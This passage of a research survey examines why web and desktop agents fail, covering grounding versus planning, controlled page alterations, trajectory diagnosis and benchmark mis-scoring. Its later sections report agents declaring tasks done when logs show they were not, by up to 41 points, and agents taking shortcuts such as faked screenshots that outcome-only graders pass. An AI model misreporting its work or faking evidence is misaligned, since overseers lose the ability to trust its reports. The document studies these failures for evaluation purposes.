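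The planning score may also be too low, because Mind2Web accepts only the element the person clicked. If an agent could sensibly set either the date or the destination first, the test marks one of those choices wrong. Shlomov and colleagues expected this to lower accuracy most at the start of a task, but accuracy was higher at the start and end than in the middle. This suggests that alternative routes don't explain most of the failures, though it doesn't rule them out.

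### Why other studies blame grounding

The desktop results in UI-Vision seem to point the other way. Nayak and colleagues had general models describe the next action in words, then used a specialised grounding model, UGround-v1, to find the element. Click recall rose from 4.4% to 26.7% for GPT-4o, from 4.8% to 26.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 13.0% to 25.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In their main discussion, Nayak and colleagues conclude that these models could predict the action but not locate the element.

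Their appendix, however, attributes the same gain mainly to better choice of actions, because the grounding model only supplied coordinates. The first explanation fits better because, in the comparison with GPT-4o alone, GPT-4o still chooses the actions and only the method of locating elements changes. The second would fit a comparison with UGround-v1 alone, where GPT-4o would be the new part.

UGround-v1 also can't substitute for supplied correct answers, because its largest version found only 27.9% of named elements in UI-Vision. The combined system may often have decided on the right action but failed to click the right element. Replacing a component with a better one shows that the component matters, but not how many failures would remain if it were perfect.

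*MMBench-GUI* made two such exchanges on its single-application tasks. In the first, GPT-4o kept planning while UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a grounding model, took over locating elements, and success rose from 9.4% to 26.6%. In the second, UI-TARS-1.5-7B kept locating elements while GPT-4o took over planning, and success rose only from 23.0% to 26.6%. *MMBench-GUI* concludes that grounding is the main bottleneck.

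But the two swaps weren't equally large. In the grounding test, GPT-4o hit 2.9% of targets and UI-TARS-1.5-7B hit 64.3%. The two planners may have been much closer in ability, and replacing a planner that was almost always wrong could have helped just as much. The choice of planner mattered more on the 155 web tasks, where changing it raised success from 14.2% to 25.8%. Changing the grounding model on those tasks raised success from 3.2% to 25.8%.

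The Mind2Web finding applies only partly to dense screens. Shlomov and colleagues removed steps with duplicate elements that the model couldn't tell apart, so they would have excluded steps that used the forty cancel icons on the order page if the page code gave the icons all the same name. Their best method also relied on page code. A method that used text recognition on the screenshot alone found 70.2% of the elements. Their 90% is good evidence about elements with distinct names in the page code, but weak evidence about small, repeated icons that an agent has to find from pixels.

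The evidence from newer models is mixed. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) examined planning, execution and recovery separately, and found that the main failures included losing track of progress and choosing elements that didn't exist or looked similar to the right one. *On the Fine-Grained Planning Abilities of VLM Web Agents* (Jandial, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave nineteen vision-language models four tests of planning and found that all had limited ability to judge plans and follow the order of events. In OSWorld 2.0, agents had more trouble keeping track of requirements than carrying out individual actions.

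The claim that planning matters more than grounding is still plausible for pages with clear names and usable code, but it is unproven for dense pages. Grounding has improved a great deal since 2024, so its share of failures has probably fallen on dense pages too, but none of these studies repeats the Mind2Web comparison with current models on pages full of similar elements.

### Dividing failures between layout and meaning

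Supplying several answers introduces another problem, because the share of failures blamed on each ability depends on which answer comes first. Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks on pages like the order page and fails 80. Researchers run all the tasks again with correct layouts, with correct meanings, and with both:

| Supplied answer | Tasks that still fail |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Layout | 50 |
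| Meanings | 45 |
| Layout and meanings | 30 |

For the same agent and the same results, the order in which researchers add layout and meanings changes which one looks like the bigger problem. If they add layout first, failures fall from 80 to 50, and adding meanings then lowers them to 30, so layout appears to account for 30 failures and meaning for 20. If they add meanings first, failures fall from 80 to 45 and then to 30, so meaning appears to account for 35 and layout for only 15.

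The order in which the answers are supplied affects how many tasks are credited to each, because either answer alone is enough to rescue some tasks. Supplying the layout alone rescues 30 tasks, supplying the meanings alone rescues 35, and supplying both rescues 50. If adding the second answer never makes a rescued task fail again, then either answer alone would rescue at least 15 of the tasks (30 + 35 − 50), and these are credited to whichever answer is supplied first.

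For example, an agent might overlook the crossed circle in row 31. A complete list of elements would show it that the row has a third button, and a note that every row includes a cancel button would prompt it to look again. Help with either layout or interpretation would prevent the failure, so it can't be attributed to a single missing ability.

A fair way to divide the failures is to average over the two orders:

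- Layout: (30 + 15) / 2 = 22.5
- Meaning: (20 + 35) / 2 = 27.5
- Unexplained: 30

The three numbers add up to the original 80. Game theorists call this kind of average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint result among the people who produced it. The 22.5 for layout is therefore an average share, not a count of the tasks that failed because of layout. The original results are more useful to a developer who can fix only one ability, because they show that fixing meaning alone would recover up to 35 tasks and fixing layout alone up to 30.

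The 30 unexplained failures shouldn't all count as failures of practical problem solving. Some may come from the harness or faulty scoring, and in others the agent may have ignored the supplied answers. Supplying a correct plan as well would help separate these causes. With three answers to supply, researchers would need eight versions of the test, from no help to all three answers, and would have to average over the six orders in which the answers can be added.

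They should also rerun the tasks without any help, because agents don't always repeat their mistakes. If 8 of the 80 failed tasks succeeded on this second attempt, chance alone could account for 8 of the 30 that layout seemed to fix. Rerunning only the failed tasks with the layout supplied would hide any harm it does to the others. A list of 320 boxes makes the input much longer and may confuse an agent on tasks it had completed without it. A fall from 80 failures to 50 could mean that layout fixed 30 tasks and harmed none, or that it fixed 40 and caused 10 new failures.

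## Separating causes by changing the page

A controlled page change alters one property of a page while the task and everything else stay the same. Researchers run an agent on both versions and compare the results. If the agent succeeds on the original but fails on the altered version, the change probably contributed to the failure. This method differs from supplying answers, which gives the model extra help but leaves the page unchanged.

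On the order page, three changes would each test mainly one ability:

| Change | What stays the same | Ability mainly tested |
|---|---|---|
| Move the toolbar from the top to the bottom | Every icon and order | Layout tagging |
| Replace each crossed circle with a waste bin | The icon's size, position and effect | Semantic interpretation |
| Change the date in row 7 from 3 March to 9 March | Every icon and position | Practical problem solving |

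In all three versions, the agent should still cancel the order in row 31. The third version needs a way to distinguish that order from the one in row 7, because otherwise either would fit the request and a test that accepted only one would be unfair. Suppose each order has its own page showing when the customer placed it, at 09:15 for row 7 and 16:40 for row 31. The agent must then open both orders, which the original task didn't require.

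Changing just one property of a page can be difficult. For example, moving the toolbar from the top to the bottom also shifts the table and its cancel icons up. Leaving an empty strip where the toolbar was would keep them in place.

### Measuring the difference

Let s be 1 if the agent completes a task and 0 if it fails. Over n tasks, the paired difference is:

D = (1/n) × Σ (s on the original page − s on the altered page)

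If an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks on the original pages and 45 on the altered ones, D is 0.15, or 15 percentage points. As with supplied answers, this is a net figure, so the agent may also have completed some tasks on the altered pages that it failed on the originals. A second run on the original pages would show how many outcomes change by chance.

The same drop in percentage points is a larger relative loss for an agent that started with a lower success rate. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with everyday disturbances such as pop-ups and delays. One agent's success rate fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and another's from 31.3% to 17.9%. Both lost about 14 points, but the first lost 17% of its successes and the second lost 43%.

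### Seven abilities on altered websites

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of paired web tasks here. Its benchmark, BreakingWeb, has 519 tasks, each with one altered version, on seven self-hosted copies of services such as Gmail, Amazon and Booking.com. BreakingWeb appears to be a later form of *PrimBench*, which has the same number of tasks and tests the same seven abilities but has 530 altered variants. The *PrimBench* documentation describes the method but gives no results.

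The program can alter a website in four places:

- **Starting content:** It adds material before the page loads, such as near-identical products or phishing emails.
- **Stored data:** It rearranges what is already there, for example by scrambling timestamps or hiding a label that the task mentions.
- **Network traffic:** It delays requests, returns errors, or reports that a change succeeded when the server never received it.
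- **The page in the browser:** It covers a button, puts a label beside the wrong field, or ignores a click.

Each change to the page must be repeatable and realistic, and a competent user must be able to notice it and work around it. A checker compares the site's stored data before and after the run. The agent passes only if it made every required edit and left protected data unchanged, so a false "Saved" message does not count as success.

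Yin and colleagues label each change with the ability that an agent mainly needs to recover from it. The table shows success rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest agent they tested:

| Ability | Example of a change | Original site | Altered site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Near-identical products | 76.8% | 42.3% |
| Planning | A missing prerequisite | 69.2% | 59.6% |
| State tracking | Shuffled lists | 61.9% | 48.8% |
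| Backtracking | Errors that block the first route | 78.0% | 40.2% |
| Patience | Slow responses | 72.0% | 48.0% |
| Exploration | A hidden button | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Verification | A false "Saved" message | 80.3% | 40.8% |
| All tasks | | 72.1% | 44.5% |

"Grounding" here means choosing the right target among lookalikes and misleading content, which can require both layout tagging and semantic interpretation. The other six abilities are mostly kinds of practical problem solving. Fewer than one in twenty of the individual changes alter the page in the browser, so the benchmark is a weak test of layout tagging.

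Six agents read each page as an accessibility tree, and their success rates fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points on the changed sites. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 41.7% of the tasks it had completed on the original sites, or about 30 of every 100 tasks in the benchmark. It also completed two or three per 100 that it had previously failed, so its overall drop was 27.6 points.

In 75% of the failures that Yin and colleagues could classify for these six agents, the agent stopped as if it had finished the task, although a required change was missing. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on the Amazon copy and received a false success response. It stopped at step 5 without checking the order, which hadn't changed. It completed the same task on the original site.

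Three of the models were also tested with screenshots alone. GPT-5.4's success rate fell by only 4.6 points, from 10.2% to 5.6%, but this doesn't show robustness because the agent rarely succeeded on the original sites either. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 usually failed in this setting by repeating the same action, so they seem to have struggled to operate the page before they had anything to verify.

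People coped better with the changes. On a subset of 140 tasks, their success rate fell from 76.4% to 66.4% on the first attempt and from 80.7% to 75.0% when they repeated the task. These drops are imprecise because different people attempted the original and altered versions of each task, and the four main participants' first-attempt success rates on the original sites ranged from 60% to 89%.

### Changing appearance, click rules and reliability

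In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed websites to target three stages of an agent's work: perceiving the page, choosing an action and carrying it out. They built 10 websites with 149 tasks and ran every task on the original site and on six altered versions. The table gives the average score, measured as the share of checkpoints passed, for eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

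| Stage | Change | Average score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original site | 53.9% | |
| Perception | Altered text sizes, rotated and shifted elements | 45.8% | 8.1 points |
| Perception | Fragmented text and decoy elements in the page code | 49.9% | 4.0 points |
| Action choice | Some controls need a double-click, and the page explains this | 31.3% | 22.6 points |
| Action choice | Some controls need a double-click, without an explanation | 26.2% | 27.7 points |
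| Execution | Clicks and text entries fail at random | 46.2% | 7.7 points |
| Execution | Pop-ups interrupt the task | 43.0% | 10.9 points |

The people tested passed every checkpoint in every version.

Only one of the two double-click versions states the rule. The explanation raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 28.9% to 39.0%, but GLM-4.6V's only from 20.5% to 20.8%. Even with the explanation, Claude Opus 4.5 stayed well below its 55.0% on the original sites, so not knowing the rule can't be its only problem. It may have overlooked the explanation or failed to apply it consistently.

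The perception drops may understate how much these models depend on a clear page. Each model received both screenshots and HTML, so it could rely on one when the other was confusing. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 13.4 points when the page's appearance changed but only 3.5 when the HTML became noisy, which suggests it relied more on the screenshots.

Changes in appearance also did less harm than other disturbances in the tests by Wu and colleagues, which applied 42 kinds of disturbance to seven agent systems on 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks. Each agent had three attempts at a task and passed if at least one succeeded. The last column below gives the change in an agent's route, calculated as the number of steps to replace, delete or insert to turn one run into the other, divided by the length of the original run.

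| Type of disturbance | Share of successes lost | Change in route |
|---|---|---|
| Timing, such as delays and interruptions | 35.3% | 1.06 |
| Misleading or contradictory content | 26.7% | 0.96 |
| Unexpected responses to actions | 23.1% | 0.80 |
| Appearance and visibility | 16.0% | 1.15 |

Changes in appearance reduced successes the least but altered the agents' routes the most. Even when an agent completed both versions, the average change in route was 0.81. Some of that is ordinary variation, since two runs on an unaltered page would also differ.

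Disturbances sometimes made agents less safe too. Claude Computer Use, Anthropic's agent for operating a computer, avoided unsafe actions and consequences in 98.6% of its runs under normal conditions and 78.6% under disturbed ones. These figures are based on safety ratings by GPT-5.5, which matched human ratings about 97% of the time in a smaller check.

Step limits may account for part of the losses in both studies. Wu and colleagues allowed only 10 steps, so each step an agent spent closing a pop-up left fewer for the task. Bai and colleagues allowed 100, but on the double-click sites the models averaged between 79 and 98 steps, while people needed about 8.

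### Which item attracts the agent

Some tasks have no single right answer, and appearance can then affect what an agent chooses. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) altered one item on each of five saved web pages: a laptop on Amazon, earphones on eBay, hotels on Booking and Expedia, and a news article on NPR. They made 48 visual variants without changing the item's text or function. For each variant, they measured:

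Δ = share of runs that chose the altered item − share that chose the original item

Across four models, a coloured background raised an item's selection rate by an average of 11.7 points. Enlarging the item to 1.5 times its normal size gave a rate 20 points higher than shrinking it to 0.8 times. Moving the item further down usually lowered its rate. On Booking, UI-TARS chose the hotel in 18% of runs when it was listed first and never when it was in the middle. Fonts and text colours had no consistent effect.

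Blurring the whole item, including its text, usually reduced clicks much more than blurring only its picture. Yu and colleagues conclude that agents rely heavily on text. Qwen3-VL-8B was an exception, and its results show how two changes can reduce clicks for different reasons:

| Version of the item | Runs that chose it | Runs whose written reasoning mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 55% |
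| Moved to the sidebar | 8% | 25% |
| Slightly blurred picture | 6% | 57% |

When the item was in the sidebar, the model seems to have overlooked it more often. When the picture was blurred, the model mentioned the item as often as before but usually chose something else. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model noticed, but the two changes would have looked almost the same from clicks alone.

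These percentages measure preference, so a lower figure isn't necessarily worse. A similar test on the order page could measure mistakes. Researchers could give row 7 an orange background and check whether agents cancelled that order more often, even though the correct order to cancel was still the one in row 31.

### Repairing the page

Researchers can also make a page easier for agents and see whether failures disappear. *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (Gao, 2026) compared versions of 60 interactive components, such as menus, date pickers and sliders. One version of each used plain HTML with standard controls, and the others used eight popular libraries of prebuilt components.

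With the same goals and content, a mid-sized model succeeded in 91% of attempts with plain HTML and 68.3% to 86.7% with the libraries. It tried each component three times, for 180 attempts per library. Plain HTML had about eight more successes than the best library, which could be chance, but about 41 more than the worst. Common problems were choices that appeared only after a click, controls whose role or state was unclear in the code, and results that left little trace on the page.

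Repairing a page gives more direct evidence of why an agent fails on it. In one series of repairs, correcting the roles and names in the code raised success from 43% to 67%, and then making the available choices and current state explicit raised it to 90%. This suggests that the original page lacked information the model could use.

Gao then tested Affora, a set of design rules and components based on these findings. On a shop site, introducing a known fault lowered success from 33 to 16 of 216 attempts, and repairing it raised success to 34, so the fault probably caused the drop. But the agents failed about 85% of attempts even before Gao introduced the fault, so most of their failures had other causes.

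The repairs helped mainly where a page had a relevant fault:

| Page or task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shop components that were already sound | 18% | 18% |
| Administration site, target already visible | 93% | 90% |
| Administration site, target hidden under an unhelpful label | 23% | 64% |
| WebShop, with the original Affora rules | 8% | 8% |
| WebShop, after adding a rule for hidden radio buttons | 8% | 68% |

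Gao also gave five components 16 visual themes while keeping the underlying information the same. Agents reading page code still succeeded 99.5% of the time, and agents using images succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 94% for the standard appearance. These results are compatible with the effects of colour and size on shopping choices, because each task here had a correct control to find, whereas the shopping agents chose among several acceptable items.

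*Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) revised a word processor to follow four rules: keep important states visible, keep layouts and controls consistent, provide explicit controls for each step, and make instructions easy for agents to use. One revision enlarged the buttons. Another replaced dragging an image with buttons for moving and rotating it.

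With all four rules together, Qwen3-VL's success rate rose from 13% to 59%, and Agent-S3's, which combines a planning model with a grounding model, rose from 21% to 61%. People who compared screenshots of the two versions usually rated them equally usable. These results come from desktop software. Liu and colleagues also wrote tasks that depended on the parts they had revised, so the gains would probably be smaller across everything people do with a word processor.

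These comparisons changed the page and kept the model the same, so part of the failure came from the page. A site owner could fix that part without waiting for a better model. A better model might also handle the unrepaired page, but Gao tested only small and mid-sized models.

### When one change tests several abilities

Recovering from one change to a page may take several abilities, so a failure does not necessarily reflect the ability the change was aimed at. The *PrimBench* documentation therefore goes too far in stating that a failure on a change aimed at verification reflects verification. In the failed Amazon return, the change was labeled "backtracking", but the agent's mistake was failing to check whether the return had gone through.

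About 40% of the changes that Yin and colleagues tested combine alterations in two or three places. In one task, the agent must put the cheapest electronics item in the basket. The altered site adds three similar charging cables at the same price of $7.99 and silently ignores the first two attempts to add any product. The label for this change is "grounding", but an agent could choose the right cable and still fail because it didn't check the basket.

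The tie also makes the test unfair. The checker accepts only the original cable, although the three new ones cost the same, so an agent that adds one of them fails despite following the instruction. The order times would prevent this on the order page.

Results for separate groups of changes suggest how much the combination matters. Success fell by 4.8 points with lookalikes alone, 51.5 points with silent failures alone, and 57.1 points with both. If the effects simply added up, the combined drop would be 56.3 points. The extra effect of combining them is therefore:

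57.1 − (4.8 + 51.5) = 0.8 points

This suggests that silent failures caused most of the combined drop. But the three groups contained different tasks, so differences in difficulty could also affect the comparison. A stronger test would run every task in four versions: the original, one with lookalikes, one with silent failures, and one with both.

Changing even one icon can involve two abilities. On the order page, a waste bin may look much like the lidded box that means "archive", especially at 18 pixels. An agent that clicks the wrong one may have misunderstood the new symbol or failed to tell the two pictures apart. If the errors disappeared in another version with both icons enlarged, poor visibility would be the likelier cause.

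When Liu and colleagues made important states easier to see, Agent-S3's success rate rose from 26% to 49%, but the share of runs that failed because of reasoning errors also rose, from 25% to 37%. This could be because agents that would previously have failed to find a control now got far enough to make a reasoning error. The change probably didn't make the model's reasoning worse.

A control change can test whether any unfamiliar page would cause the same drop in success. Li, Sun and colleagues used one when they slid screenshots without moving the target into or out of a weak zone. On the order page, researchers could move the toolbar in one version and an unused help panel in another. If both moves lowered success equally, the toolbar's position would be a poor explanation for the drop.

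### From altered pages to ordinary ones

How much an agent's performance drops depends partly on how severe the change is. Bai and colleagues made 35% of affected actions fail, far more than would fail on a normal website. A lower rate would probably have caused a smaller drop. Rotated text and an unexplained double-click rule are also uncommon on real sites, so these tests are better at finding weaknesses than at predicting how often agents will fail in everyday use.

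The average drop in success rate on BreakingWeb also depends heavily on which changes the researchers included. Three kinds (lookalikes, false success messages and outdated responses) make up about two thirds of the individual changes. The six text-based agents' success rates fell by 18 to 28 percentage points on the full set, and by 10 to 19 points without these three kinds.

To estimate the effect on ordinary pages, researchers would also need to know how common each problem is. Suppose half of all tasks involved lookalikes and one in a thousand involved a silent failure. With the drops that Yin and colleagues measured, lookalikes would lower overall success by 2.4 points (0.5 × 4.8), and silent failures by about 0.05 points (0.001 × 51.5). Lookalikes would cause nearly fifty times as many failed tasks, even though a silent failure is far more likely to make a given task fail.

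## Diagnosing whole runs and checking the scores

Testing an agent with supplied answers or altered pages requires new runs, but a researcher can also study a failed run by reading its trajectory, the recorded sequence of the agent's observations and actions. The usual aim is to find the first decisive error, the earliest mistake without which the agent would have succeeded.

### Reading back from the wrong click

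Suppose an agent has to cancel the most recent unshipped order from Lyon and does the following:

1. It filters the table by city, which leaves three orders.
2. It notes their dates and statuses: 3 March and packed, 12 March and shipped, 2 March and packed. The last date is really 9 March.
3. It decides to cancel the order from 3 March.
4. It sorts the table from newest to oldest. The order it noted as 2 March now appears above the one from 3 March.
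5. It clicks the crossed circle in the bottom row, checks the order number in the dialog and confirms.
6. It opens the order, sees "Cancelled" and reports success.

The agent cancelled the wrong order, but its click hit the icon it was aiming for. Its choice in step 3 also followed from its notes, and the same reasoning would have led it to the right order if the notes had contained "9 March". The first decisive error was therefore in step 2, and it caused the wrong choice, click and report. It was an error of semantic interpretation if the date was legible in the image the model received, and a harness error if it wasn't. A researcher could test this diagnosis by supplying the correct dates after step 2 and letting the agent continue.

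The sorted table in step 4 contradicted the agent's notes, and the agent missed it. This seems to be common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Labelling a run by the last thing that went wrong can also hide very different causes. The same study traced back 44 runs labelled "incorrect verification" and found that the failures had begun with wrong decisions (16), fabrications (16), corrupted handoffs between agents (6), misread observations (4) and defective instructions (2).

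Researchers also need a rule for errors that the agent could still have corrected. *SGR-Bench* (2026), which tests search agents, labels the earliest root cause from which the run could not recover. On the order page, someone could argue that in step 4 the agent could still have corrected the misread date, so the decisive error was its failure to notice the contradiction. The same run would then be labelled a verification error instead of a reading error.

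Some runs have no single decisive error. *SearchAuditor* (2026) discards runs in which several independent errors matter about equally, which makes its labels less ambiguous but excludes some of the most complicated failures. *EgoUseBench* (2026) lets its judge model leave the cause blank when there is too little evidence, and 242 of its 1,505 failures have no label.

### Scoring the steps along the way

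Reading every trajectory by hand is slow, so some benchmarks divide tasks into subgoals. In OSWorld-Pro, Zhilin Wang and colleagues divide 305 Linux desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, with 67,264 human labels. The tasks use desktop programs, so the results are indirect evidence about web pages.

For each step of a run, people answered four questions in order: which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible in the environment, whether the step made visible progress towards it, and whether the step completed it. If the subgoal was impossible, the answers to the last two questions were also "no".

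The subgoals depend on one another, so one failure can block everything after it. In the labelled runs, agents completed 65.3% of subgoals and never attempted 23.1%, which is about two thirds of the ones they missed. Many of the unattempted subgoals probably result from an earlier failure, so counting each one as a separate weakness would make the agents look less capable than they are.

To score new runs, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge, which reads the whole trajectory with all its screenshots. It agreed with the human labels on whether a subgoal was completed in 94.1% of cases, compared with 95.6% for a second person. The table covers only feasible subgoals:

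| Model | Tasks with every subgoal completed | Subgoals completed | Clicks that made progress | Keyboard actions that made progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 86.9% | 73.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 58.0% | 41.9% | 54.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 32.1% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 79.3% |
| Minimax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 39.0% | 78.2% |

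The gap between the first two columns shows how much partial success a final score leaves out. Minimax M3, for example, finished fewer than a third of the tasks but completed more than half of the subgoals. Wang and colleagues also compare Claude Opus 5's 75.7% with its 83.4% on the older OSWorld benchmark, but those scores come from different tasks, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of counting subgoals.

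Qwen 3.8 27B and Minimax M3 have similar scores in the first two columns, but they seem to fail for different reasons. 61% of Minimax M3's clicks made no progress, compared with 17% of Qwen's. Its keyboard actions worked about as well as Qwen's, which suggests a problem with pointing rather than with planning in general. Wang and colleagues looked more closely at Minimax M3's runs and found examples that support this, such as the model aiming for a window's close button and missing it.

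These percentages are not rates of missed clicks, because an accurate click makes no progress if it selects the wrong item or only rechecks finished work. The judge was also less reliable about progress than about completion. For progress, its agreement with the human labels was an average F1 score of 74.7 out of 100, while a second person reached 94.1. Large differences, such as the one between Qwen and Minimax M3, are more trustworthy than the small ones near the top of the table.

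### Tracking what each web page contained

Chung and colleagues avoid needing a judge by building logging into the websites. Their benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks on 10 self-hosted sites, including an online shop, a mail service and a housing site. A simple model of each site holds its current state, including the open page, the active filters and the item details on display. Every click that matters to the task goes through this model, which redraws the page. The log can therefore record "click at (1272, 597)" as "starred the repository".

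Each task has exactly one correct item, often among similar items whose differences appear only on their detail pages. Exploration counts as successful if the correct item was the last one the agent opened before trying to finish. Execution success is the share of the runs with successful exploration in which the agent then completed the task.

| Agent | Overall success | Exploration | Execution |
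|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 31.4% | 43.6% | 55.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 31.9% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 32.6% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.9% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| OpenAI's agent, with GPT-5.4 | 82.2% | 87.7% | 86.2% |

The three small agents have nearly the same overall success, but UI-TARS found the right item slightly more often and then finished the task less often. The two stages don't account for every success. For Fara, 43.6% of 55.7% is only 24.3%, so at least 7 in every 100 tasks succeeded despite a logged exploration failure. Overall success also includes runs in which the agent reached the right item and had enough information to act but never took the final action. On the order page, an agent could pass under that rule if it opened the order from 9 March but left it active.

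The log also shows where a failed run diverged from a successful one. Chung and colleagues compare two such runs of the same task and find the last state that both reached. They call the failure a delayed commit if only the successful agent finished there, a premature commit if only the failed agent did, and a wrong branch otherwise. The most common first step in a wrong branch was opening the wrong item (28 to 41%, depending on the agent). For four of the five agents, the step most often skipped before a premature commit was opening an item's details.

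This method would place the split in the failed Lyon run after the filter, when a successful agent opened the order from 9 March and the failed one selected the order from 3 March. Both agents had the same table on the screen. A researcher can't tell from the log whether the failed agent misread a date, compared the dates wrongly or clicked in the wrong row, because the log records what the page displayed, not what the model read. To tell a layout error from an error in interpretation, the researcher would still need the agent's notes or its answer to a question about the same screen.

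### Failures that weren't failures

An evaluator has to check that an agent really failed before blaming it. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Zihan Dong and colleagues examined 150 public trajectories that five benchmarks had scored as failures, 93 on web tasks and 57 on desktop tasks. Two models judged every trajectory, and two groups of people reviewed all the cases where the models disagreed and a sample of those where they agreed.

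The verdict was wrong in 23 cases (15.3%). In 16 of them, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected it. For example, WebArena's checker rejected a correct list of five recommended books. In the other 7, the task was broken. One required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery, and others involved search engines that didn't work or CAPTCHAs. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 22%.

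Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and these average rates apply to its 40 failures. About 4 of those failures would really be successes and about 2 would be broken tasks, so its corrected score would be 64 out of 98, or 65%. But Dong and colleagues didn't audit any passes, and any failures wrongly scored as passes would lower the corrected score.

Graders can pass many runs that should fail. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that inspects files, screenshots and actions for shortcuts such as faked screenshots. GPT-5.5's pass rate was 53.5% when the grader looked only at the outcome and 33.3% after this inspection. *VeriCUA* (2026) used an agent to verify 814 recorded runs from AndroidWorld, OSWorld and WebArena. The agent's verdict differed from the benchmark's in 81 runs, and either verdict could have been wrong.

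### Why grounding errors can look rare

Dong and colleagues then assigned causes to the 122 genuine failures:

| Cause | Failures | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and feedback | 48 (39.3%) | Repeating an action that has no effect (36), stopping too early (8), missing or wrong checks (4) |
| Planning | 43 (35.2%) | Repeating a plan that doesn't work (20), breaking an instruction (18), relying on a feature that doesn't exist (5) |
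| Execution and grounding | 17 (13.9%) | Choosing the wrong position or control (9), faulty tool commands (6), losing earlier information (2) |
| Other or unclear | 14 (11.5%) | |

On these figures, planning and verification errors far outnumber grounding errors. This is useful evidence about the five benchmarks, but there are several reasons not to extend the result to dense screens.

The largest group may contain hidden grounding errors. If a click lands in the 6-pixel gap between two cancel icons, nothing changes on the screen, and an agent that doesn't notice may click the same spot until it runs out of steps. The audit's general rule is to label the earliest failure, which here is the missed click. But under a more specific rule, repeated actions count as a verification failure if the agent has a workable plan and doesn't notice that the actions have no effect. A scaling bug in the harness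 could also cause repeated missed clicks.

The categories also don't include misreading, so a judge would have to put the misread date from the Lyon run under a planning or verification label, or under "other". The two model judges agreed on 92.7% of the verdicts but only moderately on causes, even with fixed categories (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Finally, Dong and colleagues didn't select tasks for small or crowded elements, or measure how errors changed with density. The 70.0% grounding-error rate in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* doesn't contradict the audit because it uses different definitions, but the two figures show how much the mix of errors can depend on the pages, the agent and the labels.

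### Letting the page keep the record

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) scores agents using events that the page logs. Its six mock sites, all in Russian, cover activities such as buying rail tickets and searching for hotels. When an agent adds something to the basket, the site logs an event with the item's identifier and quantity. Each task lists the events it requires, and the agent passes only if the log contains all of them. In a rail task with seven conditions, an agent that meets six but chooses the wrong fare scores zero.

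On the order page, the task would require a cancellation event with the number of the 9 March order. The log of a failed run would also help diagnose the error. An archive event suggests that the agent clicked the wrong icon, a cancellation in row 30 that it missed its target by a row, and a cancellation of the Lyon order from 3 March that it made a mistake with the dates. None of these events proves the cause, since an agent can also choose row 30 on purpose.

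The benchmark separately records whether the agent declared the task finished. The table shows some of the 24 combinations of model and harness:

| Model | Harness | Agent declared success | Log confirmed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | OpenManus | 100% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | OpenHands | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenManus | 100% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenHands | 63.8% | 62.5% |
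| Qwen3.8-27B | OpenManus | 100% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Screenshots only | 49.3% | 48.0% |

In 18 of the 24 combinations, agents declared success more often than the log showed it. The largest gap was 41 points, for GPT-5.6 Luna with OpenManus. In five combinations, agents declared success less often than the log showed it, because they completed tasks and then ended without declaring that they had finished. Gemini with OpenHands did this in 18 of its 87 confirmed successes. An agent's own report is therefore a poor substitute for an independent check, and the report's bias depends partly on the harness.

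Of the 152 tasks, 65 are originals and 87 are variants that change how the page looks or works. For example, one hotel page has a pop-up calendar and another has a field for typing the date. All but five of the variants change a single control or the colour theme. The request and the check stay the same because every version of a control logs the same event. A checker that looks for particular elements in the page code, by contrast, can break when the design changes.

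Emelyanov and colleagues propose to measure sensitivity to a control as:

Δ = success on the original tasks − success on their variants

They haven't yet reported this figure for any agent. The figure also wouldn't identify the missing ability by itself, because replacing a control can change the page code, the layout and the number of actions at the same time. If the order page had buttons labelled "Cancel" instead of crossed circles, an agent might do better because it understood the word or because the buttons were larger.

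### When the harness or the answer format moves the score

Qwen3.8-27B scored about 28 points lower with the screenshot-only harness than with OpenManus. OpenManus supplies page code as well as a screenshot and lets the model choose elements directly, while the other harness requires coordinates. The model may have understood the screenshots equally well in both cases and lost points only by giving inaccurate coordinates, so the drop is not clear evidence of poor vision.

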